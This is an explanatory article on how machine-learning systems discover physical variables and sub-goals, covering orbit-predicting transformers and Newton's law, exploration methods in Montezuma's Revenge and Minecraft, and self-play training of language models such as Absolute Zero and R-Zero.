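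They simulated 10 million sequences, each showing one to ten planets moving around a sun. Each sequence had 1,000 positions with two coordinates apiece, for a total of 20 billion tokens, the units of data the network processes. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token, as a language model does with text. On solar systems outside its training data, its R² for positions was above 0.9999. When predicting one step ahead, it had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planet had not moved.

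Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. Researchers train copies of the network on new tasks, with only a few examples of each, and examine how the copies extrapolate to other inputs, which depends on the network's inductive bias.

The simplest version uses a token that moves left or right along five squares. Different sequences of moves can end on the same square. Each square gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the network trains on 100 labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the square should give the same answer for any two sequences that end on the same one. Across many random labellings, it should often give different answers for sequences that end on different squares. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving matching answers when the square was the same and 0.68 for distinguishing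 different squares. The LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For the planets, each new task was to predict a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The researchers made 100 tasks with 100 examples each and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each one. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

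Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks may instead learn only enough about the board to pick legal moves. Several types of network, trained on lists of moves, chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Telling two such boards apart would not help a network that only has to produce a legal move.

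The force test is based on Newton's law, which makes the force between a sun and a planet proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues gave the orbit network the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

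| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The oracle for this test only looked up the two most similar known states. With the right variables, even this crude method produced predictions that led to the correct law in all five samples.

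All five samples in the table are predictions by the same trained network on different random points from the same test set. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no simple formula fits, so the disagreement among the formulas shows that the predictions followed no simple law, not that the network contained five laws of gravity.

The oracle was given the masses, which could also make the comparison seem unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a model cannot infer it from positions alone. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. Those two values determine the combined effect of the masses for that orbit, so the model only has to learn how force depends on distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula, m₁/e^r, was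 still wrong.

Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the test. They received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Newton's law is common in the texts such models learn from, but they may have failed to recognise that it applied, or made errors in calculating the other 440 values.

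### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to three features of the network's design. One is the way it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network began with a random list of 768 numbers for every token, so it had to learn from data which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the network's numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without precise positions, the network could not calculate a planet's distance from the sun or the force on it.

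More data improves the map, but slowly. In a simpler problem with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The simplest remedy is to use the coordinates themselves as inputs, so that nearby positions have nearby values from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues explain that when the network predicts a long path, it uses each predicted position as input for the next one, so small errors build up until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit these errors because the network has to choose from a fixed set of positions. To make coordinates work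 better, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried.

The network now learned Kepler's description. Linear readouts of its internal numbers recovered the lengths of the ellipse's axes and the direction in which the ellipse pointed, with an R² of about 0.998. For the gravitational force, the R² was only about 0.9.

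Newton's description appeared when the researchers shortened the network's context, meaning the number of past positions it could use, from 100 to two. If a planet is at position rₜ now and was at rₜ₋₁ one short time step Δt earlier, its next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)².

The term 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ is where the planet would go if it continued in a straight line at constant speed. The rest comes from the sun's pull, which causes an acceleration aₜ whose size is proportional to 1/r². In the units of the experiment, a planet at distance 1 ends up about 0.04 away from the straight line after one step. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve, but two positions alone do not determine an ellipse, so the network has to calculate the pull. With a context of two, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the properties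 of the ellipse.

Liu and colleagues describe the three biases as general: nearby positions should have similar representations, predictions should survive small errors, and the next state should depend only on the recent past. None of these is specific to gravity, and much of physics satisfies all three. However, the researchers chose a context of two past positions because they knew that Newton's law determines acceleration, so predicting the next position requires the previous two. They also searched the network for the force because they already knew it mattered. They acknowledge that an autonomous "AI Physicist" would need some further mechanism to find and write down the law by itself.

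An automated search could easily have tried both context lengths, but it would have picked the wrong one if it used the usual standard, cross-validation on similar orbits. The network with a context of 100 made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so the search would have chosen Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law. A test on other kinds of motion might reverse the ranking. For example, a comet that passes the sun once and never returns does not follow an ellipse, although Newton's law still applies to it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in such unfamiliar cases, but a person or program would first have to decide that those cases matter.

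The two studies measure slightly different things. Liu and colleagues simplified the problem to one planet, one time interval and one fixed strength of gravity, so their network did not have to handle different masses. They also looked for the force with linear readouts, which can find a quantity even if the network does not use it in its predictions. Vafa and colleagues prefer to test how a network learns new tasks.

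The inductive bias probe may have its own weakness, because it retrains the network before measuring it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) treats the dispute as unresolved and warns that invasive adaptation can corrupt the physics a network has learned. If so, a poor score might reflect damage from the retraining. In the Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues varied the amount of retraining, and the transformer's scores changed by less than 0.08 between 10 and 500 steps. Gradual damage is therefore an unlikely explanation there, but the first ten steps could still have caused harm.

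Language models can also choose experiments, so they can intervene in ways that a passive video doesn't allow. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests them in simulated worlds with invented laws. In one world, a constant force pushes every object north. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to 16 rounds of experiments and proposed a force between objects that weakens with distance as 1/r, but it missed the northward push. A single failure is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that the ability to intervene is not sufficient, because the model still has to consider that an unfamiliar variable might exist.

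### A physicist from 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. As The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports, he would train an AI system with a knowledge cut-off of 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Passing would be a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he described true creativity as formulating the right questions and hypotheses, so solving a problem someone else has stated, as AI systems now do in mathematics, would not be enough.

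General relativity is a good test of whether a system can find new variables. Newton's theory describes gravity with a single number at each point in space, the potential. Einstein's theory uses ten numbers at each point in space and time, and they describe geometry. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, but nobody had yet found the ten-number description. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Predicting Mercury's position very accurately would not be enough to pass the test, because a curve-fitting program could do so by adding this small rotation to the planet's ellipse, without any new theory.

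虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, predicts that a language model would fail a version of the test with a cut-off of 1901 and special relativity as the goal. It argues that the model would judge plausibility by the standards of old texts, and so would try to repair the old theory instead of giving up absolute time. Einstein also learned physics from old texts, so learning from them cannot fully explain the predicted failure. The commentary bases its prediction on how language models work and does not report a trial.

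By 2026 several groups had trained language models on old texts, some with the proposed test in mind. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Simon Willison notes on his blog that its makers cite Hassabis's question, although their cut-off comes long after general relativity. *GPT-1905* has an earlier cut-off but is much smaller, with 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens of text. That text includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens, so a model of this size might fail the test because it lacks general ability, not creativity.

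A success would also be hard to trust because later text can leak into the training data. Old books come with modern introductions, and archives contain wrong dates. Talkie could name the years of Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* (2026). *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* exists as a separate model because the standard GPT-1900 includes some later data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall events after its cut-off, its training data probably includes later text. A few sentences about curved space could spoil the 1911 test, and a check based on well-known events might not detect them.

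*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a version of GPT-1900 trained with reinforcement learning on observations that contradict 19th-century physics, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to reason about why the old physics fails to explain them. The developers chose these observations knowing that they had led to new theories. A physicist in 1900 had no such list and faced many other puzzles, most of which the old physics could eventually explain.

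## Finding sub-goals in games with rare rewards

The networks that predicted orbits got a correction after every prediction, but an agent in a game may act for thousands of steps before it receives any reward. Until then, it needs sub-goals to work towards. The classic test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms, collects keys to open doors, and avoids enemies and traps.

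### Why trial and error fails

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. Before the first reward there is nothing to repeat, so the agent has to find it by acting at random. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four possible actions each time. The chance that random play gets them all right is

(1/4)^20 = 1/1,099,511,627,776,

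or about once in 10^12 tries. A computer making a million tries per second would need about 13 days on average. For 30 correct choices it would need about 36,500 years.

The first key in Montezuma's Revenge is relatively easy to find because many routes lead to it. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Later rewards are harder to reach. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that some rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

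A sub-goal halfway would greatly reduce the number of tries. If the agent could recognise that its first ten choices were correct and continue from there, each half would take about 4^10, or one million, tries, for a total of two million instead of a trillion. But the game gives no points at the halfway mark, so the agent needs another way to identify it.

### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to add a bonus for novelty, a form of intrinsic motivation, to the game's reward. The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state, for example 1/√n on the nth visit, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This works on a small grid but not in a video game, where exactly the same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count would be 1.

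A more flexible bonus uses prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict what it will see next, and the bonus is the size of the network's error. Errors are small in familiar situations, so the bonus encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar ones.

This method works poorly when something never becomes predictable. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. The error for opening a door falls towards zero with repetition, so the agent ends up in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

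Burda and colleagues saw the noisy-television problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors keeps returning to something unpredictable, in the game Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. The agent with the prediction bonus went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

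Their own method, random network distillation, gives the network a different thing to predict. A first network, with random parameters that never change, turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network learns to produce the same list, g(x), from the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists:

bonus = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers in f(x) have no meaning, but the same screen always produces the same numbers, so the prediction error on a screen falls as the agent sees more screens like it. Real static could still cause some trouble because it never shows the same picture twice. Other methods make static less attractive more directly by rewarding the improvement in prediction instead of the error, but Burda and colleagues thought these methods needed too much computation to run at a large scale.

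With this bonus the agent averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents that never received the game's reward found more than half the rooms. They collected keys because locked doors had new rooms behind them.

They rarely finished the level, though. It has six doors and four keys, any key opens any door, and each key disappears when the player uses it. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys and walk past other doors that would earn points immediately. The bonus for a new room was too small and too distant to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long period.

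### Returning to saved states

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blame such failures on two further problems. An agent may lose track of a promising place once it has used up the bonuses nearby. It may also know the way back but fail to arrive because it makes random exploratory moves en route.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited. It picks one, favoring promising ones, and restores the game to exactly that point, as a player would load a saved game. It then takes 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous action, so that it moves in a consistent direction. Finally, it adds any new states to the archive and starts again.

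Go-Explore can't store every screen, so it groups similar ones into cells. The basic version shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image, and screens that look the same after shrinking share a cell. If the search finds a better route to a known cell, such as one with a higher score, the new route replaces the old one.

This search produces a list of button presses that works only if the game responds identically every time. In a second phase, Go-Explore therefore trains a network to match the best runs while the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions. The scores below are averages under such conditions.

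| Agent | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | What people supplied besides the screen and the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error bonus | 400 | A formula for the bonus |
| No bonus | 2,497 | Nothing |
| Average human | 4,753 | – |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | A formula for the bonus |
| Go-Explore, basic version | 43,791 | A simulator that can restore saved states |
| Go-Explore, walking back to states | 97,728 | Chosen variables: room, position, level and keys |
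| Go-Explore, both aids | 1,731,645 | The restoring simulator and the chosen variables |

The last score is above the human record of 1.2 million and about 40 times the score of the basic version. The main difference between the two versions is that people decided which variables mattered in the higher-scoring one. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote small programs to read the room number, the player's position, the level and the keys from the screen, and used those values to define the cells. They also made the search favour states with more keys, so the system didn't have to learn that keys were valuable.

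Restoring a saved state is impossible in the physical world, so the researchers also built the version that walks back, using a network trained to reach a requested cell. It scored far less than the version with both aids, but still reached 20 times the average human score.

The same approach worked on a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. A standard algorithm found no rewards in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful runs for all four shelves, and networks trained on those runs succeeded in 99% of trials. People again chose the variables, which included the gripper's position and whether it was holding the object.

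### Options and why they collapse

Go-Explore treats sub-goals as places to return to. A skill, such as walking to the nearest door, is a more reusable kind of sub-goal. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a skill an option, which has three parts: a start condition for where the agent can use it, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a stopping rule. The option for walking to a door might start anywhere in a room and stop at the doorway. A higher-level policy chooses the next option each time one stops.

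People can write options by hand, but in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained each option's policy and stopping rule entirely on the reward for the task. They had to specify only the number of options, and they let every option start anywhere. On a small map of four rooms, the options tended to stop near the doorways, which a person might also have chosen as sub-goals.

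Over time, however, training on reward shortens the options. Let Q(s, o) be the reward the agent can expect in state s if it continues with option o, and V(s) the reward it can expect if it chooses again. The training rule looks at the difference

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s),

and makes the option more likely to stop wherever A is negative. Suppose the best option in some state is worth 10 points and the current one 9.9. An agent that always picks the best option can expect 10 points from choosing again, so A is −0.1 and the current option becomes more likely to stop. If the current option is already the best, A is 0 and nothing changes. A is never positive, so nothing makes the options last longer. Many end up lasting a single step, which makes them ordinary actions under another name. Bacon and colleagues expected this, because single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task.

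*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the opposite collapse, in which options never stop and one of them covers the whole task. An agent with a single endless option is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and it can earn as much reward as one that divides the task sensibly. The reward therefore does not favor useful sub-goals over either extreme.

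Every repair adds an incentive that the task reward lacks. Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to A, so that an option stops only if choosing again is better by more than 0.01. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justifies a similar term on the grounds that choosing an option takes more computation than following one. The agent therefore loses a fixed number of points each time it switches. If the penalty is 0.2 points, the agent will stay with the 9.9-point option, since switching would gain only 0.1. The penalty averages about 0.02 points per step for options that last ten steps, compared with 0.2 for options that last one.

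Someone has to set this penalty for switching options. If it's too low, options still shrink, and if it's too high, the agent never switches. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead calculates the penalty from the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, so it adapts to the situation.

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, describe several other approaches:

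| Approach | Extra pressure |
|---|---|
| Termination critic | Each option should end in a predictable set of states |
| Manager and worker | A manager network sets a target, and a worker network earns reward for moving towards it |
| Diversity Is All You Need | An observer should be able to tell from the agent's state which skill it is using |

The diversity method needs no task reward. A second network predicts which skill is running, and the agent's reward is log q − log p, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the network gives every skill the same probability, and log 8, or about 2.1, if it is certain and correct. The agent learns eight distinguishable behaviors, but all of them may be useless for the task.

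A recent reanalysis raises doubts about whether learned options caused the gains that researchers attributed to them. On the four-room map, agents with more options reach the goal faster. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, repeated the experiment but forced every option to stop after one step, which removes any sub-goal. In one version of the task, increasing the number of options from one to eight still cut the average journey from 963 steps to 123. With learned stopping rules, it fell from 963 to 117, and the difference between 117 and 123 was within the margin of error.

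The extra options served as backups. In about 60% of states, a typical option had settled on the first action that looked good, which was wrong, and had stopped trying others. With eight options, the share of states in which all of them were wrong fell from 59% to 4%. When Liu and Jing mixed some random actions into the training, a single option was enough. In the original version of the task, its average journey fell from 307 steps to 55. Better scores with more options are therefore poor evidence that an agent has found good sub-goals. The study covers one algorithm, mostly on a map with 104 squares, so it doesn't show that learned sub-goals are useless in general.

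### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test because its world is huge, differs in every game and has no fixed goal. Researchers often ask agents to find a diamond. The player has to make a pickaxe from wood, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then find iron for the pickaxe that can mine diamonds. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that people who know the game take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

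The Dreamer family of agents learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practises on those predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that its version, DreamerV3, was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without recordings of human play or a curriculum. Every agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps.

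People chose the sub-goals for the agents. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) explains that the Minecraft Diamond environment rewards 12 milestones, the last of which is the diamond. This gave the agents more frequent rewards than the diamond alone would have, but they still had to discover how to reach each milestone using the images on the screen.

Dreamer 4 (2025) learned without playing the game. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and it then practised only in its world model. Across 1,000 one-hour games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. A vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4's predecessor could practise in the real game, so the low diamond rate doesn't mean that the newer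 system is worse. The researchers supplied even more of the plan this time, defining 20 tasks, a reward for each, and the order in which the agent was to attempt them.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) came closer to choosing its own sub-goals. It uses the language model GPT-4 to propose the next task, based on the player's belongings, surroundings and health, and on which tasks have succeeded and failed so far. In a desert, for instance, GPT-4 might suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

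GPT-4 then writes a short program to carry out the task. If the program fails, GPT-4 gets the error messages and tries again, and after four failed rounds Voyager moves on to another task. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. Voyager saves successful programs in a library, so a program for making sticks can become part of one for making a shovel.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as comparable agents. It made iron tools after 21 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, an agent that splits a given goal into smaller ones, needed 135. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs. It made none without its skill library, but the difference may be due to chance because there were only three runs.

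Wang and colleagues gave Voyager its top-level goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and told it not to pick tasks that were too hard. They also gave it ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting, so it didn't have to interpret images or steer with a mouse as Dreamer did. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of internet text about Minecraft, including discussion of which items players consider worth having. Voyager chose its tasks without being given a list, but much of the judgement behind its choices came from human players.

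Work from 2026 sets longer tasks but still measures progress with lists of milestones. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tracks ten milestones on the way to a diamond and adds 14 for killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of how agents explore Minecraft, one AI agent designs the scene, another sets the milestones and a third criticises the results. A different agent plays the game, and a program must be able to check every milestone from facts such as the player's position and belongings.

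### Choosing goals without a score

Exploration is close to solved in games that have a score and a simulator that can restore any state. Go-Explore's search found runs that beat human performance in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. Even a rare score matters, because it shows which of the places the search has reached were worth reaching.

Seeking novelty is a poor substitute for finding sub-goals. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suspect that it did so because dangerous situations are hard to stay in, so they were rare in its experience and still counted as novel.

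Learning progress is a better measure. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods that compare an agent's current and past performance on each goal and have it practise the goals where performance has changed most. If its success rate has risen from 20% to 50% on one goal and from 98% to 99% on another, the agent practises the first. It ignores goals that depend on pure chance, because practice doesn't improve its performance on them. This keeps the difficulty about right but doesn't ensure that the goals are useful, since an agent could also make steady progress at jumping over skulls.

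According to the survey, finding a general measure of how interesting a goal is remains an open problem. The survey suggests using the common sense of language models where human knowledge is relevant, and Voyager shows that this can work in a game that people have written about at length. To test how much this depends on that writing, researchers could rename Minecraft's items and change its recipes, much as they hid the column names in tables. The agent would then have to judge from its own experience which items were useful. An automatic checker could not do this for it, because a checker can confirm that an agent has reached a milestone, proved a lemma or solved a training problem it set itself, but needs a further aim to determine whether doing so was worthwhile.

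## Language models that set their own training tasks

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems that people have written or collected, along with the answers. In self-play, the language model both writes the problems and solves them, and it earns a separate reward for each role. The problems are sub-goals of a sort, since the model solves them only to get better at other things. A model that chose its problems well could keep improving after the human-written ones ran out.

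### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to fill both roles. Every task concerns a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1:

| Task type | The solver sees | The solver must find |
|---|---|---|
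| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that gives 10 (3 or −3) |
| Induction | The pairs 1→2 and 2→5, and a short description | A program that also gets hidden pairs right, such as 3→10 |

In each round, the model first reads a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. For deduction and abduction, it then writes a program and an input. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a package listed as unsafe, or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output completes the task, so nobody has to supply an answer. For induction, the model takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description for it.

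The model then attempts the tasks as solver, and Python checks the results. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses half a point, and a badly formatted one loses a whole point. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Training adjusts the same parameters for both roles, and the next round starts with a larger collection of earlier tasks.

The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and even that was optional. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, so "zero data" refers only to the practice tasks.

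Zhao and colleagues compared the result with models that other groups had trained on human-written problems. All the models below are 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the scores are average percentages on standard tests.

| Model | Human-written problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
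| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero has the best overall score, though its lead on code is tiny and models trained on maths problems do better at maths. Most surprisingly, it gained 15 points in maths from practising only on code. Larger models gained more overall: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On a different model, Llama 3.1, training on human-written problems worked slightly better than self-play (20.5 against 19.2).

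Learning to choose tasks accounted for only a small part of the gain. In a separate test on the general-purpose Qwen2.5, the full method raised the overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers rewarded only the solver and prompted the model for tasks, the score reached 45.4. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more: without them, the score fell to 43.8.

### How hard a task should be

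Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer in Absolute Zero earns

0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, instead use

1 − 2 × |s − ½|.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula pays most for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, and R-Zero's for tasks it gets right half the time. In practice the gap is smaller, because a very hard task often produces no correct answers at all and then earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes eight attempts, the average reward in Absolute Zero is

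(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

This is about 0.07 for a 1% chance of success and 0.50 for a 50% chance. It peaks at 0.65 when the chance is about 26%.

Both formulas give zero reward when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, because reinforcement learning works by comparing better and worse attempts, and in those cases there are none to compare. Huang and colleagues chose a success rate of one half because the variance of the results, s(1 − s), is largest there.

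R-Zero trains one copy of a model, the Challenger, to write maths questions and another, the Solver, to answer them. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the most common of ten Solver answers as correct. Of the 8,000 questions in each round, it keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. After three rounds, the average maths score of a model with 4 billion parameters had risen by 6.5 points.

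### Five questions about what self-play changes

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) examined Absolute Zero with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first asked whether self-play teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate per attempt from 2% to 20%, the model becomes far more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

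The trained models did better than the original ones when k was small. When k was large, the original models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play therefore made existing abilities more reliable, with no sign of new ones.

Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot in principle go beyond the original model, because it cannot reach solutions that have zero probability. This argument is weaker than the measurements. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so the limit is whether a good solution turns up often enough for training to reinforce it. A well-chosen series of easier tasks could in theory make a rare solution common.

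The tasks became harder during training. The researchers took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the models attempt each one eight times. Later tasks had lower success rates and drew longer answers, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the original model did.

Third, they asked whether the model's outputs become less varied. Entropy measures this. If only two next words are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one of them has a 99% chance, it is about 0.08 bits. Entropy fell during self-play, as it does in other reinforcement learning, but it fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

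Training on self-set tasks left about 46% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged. Reinforcement learning on human-written problems left more unchanged, and supervised training left fewer. The researchers also tried R-Zero's reward, which favors problems the model solves about half the time, in Absolute Zero, and accuracy fell by 2%. R-Zero's success is therefore probably not due to that preference.

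### Why the loops stall

Models trained with R-Zero improve at first and then get worse. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

Wrong answers are a plausible cause. Suppose that four of the Solver's ten answers to a question are 12 and three are 15, the correct answer. The majority vote picks 12, and training then makes the Solver more likely to repeat the mistake. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers with GPT-4o and found that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. When one set of parameters played both roles, the majority answers were even less accurate and performance peaked after the first round. Absolute Zero can use a single model more safely because Python checks the answers.

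However, wrong labels do not explain the whole decline. In a second check, the 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies repetition as a problem in R-Zero's questions. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but this misses the same exercise in different words. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs is the same exercise as one about motorbikes and cars with 10 vehicles and 28 wheels. The penalty also ignores earlier rounds, so the Challenger can return to old questions. During training, the penalty fell while both types of repetition increased.

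Their remedy translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names and compares it with programs from all earlier rounds. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and averaged 52.6 in maths, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. The translation depends on another language model specialised in code. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a different remedy, which records the recurring causes of the solver's errors and bases new questions on them.

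Falling entropy makes the stall worse. As the model's answers become more alike, its attempts at a task tend to all succeed or all fail, so reinforcement learning has little difference in reward to learn from.

In formal mathematics a computer can check every proof, which prevents wrong labels, but loops stall there too. The proposer drifts towards needlessly complicated theorems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) added a third role, the Guide, which scores each proposed theorem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems that the solver has not yet solved. The targets came from a set of about 3,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. Self-play can therefore run for much longer than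 R-Zero did, at least with a perfect checker and a list of worthwhile targets.

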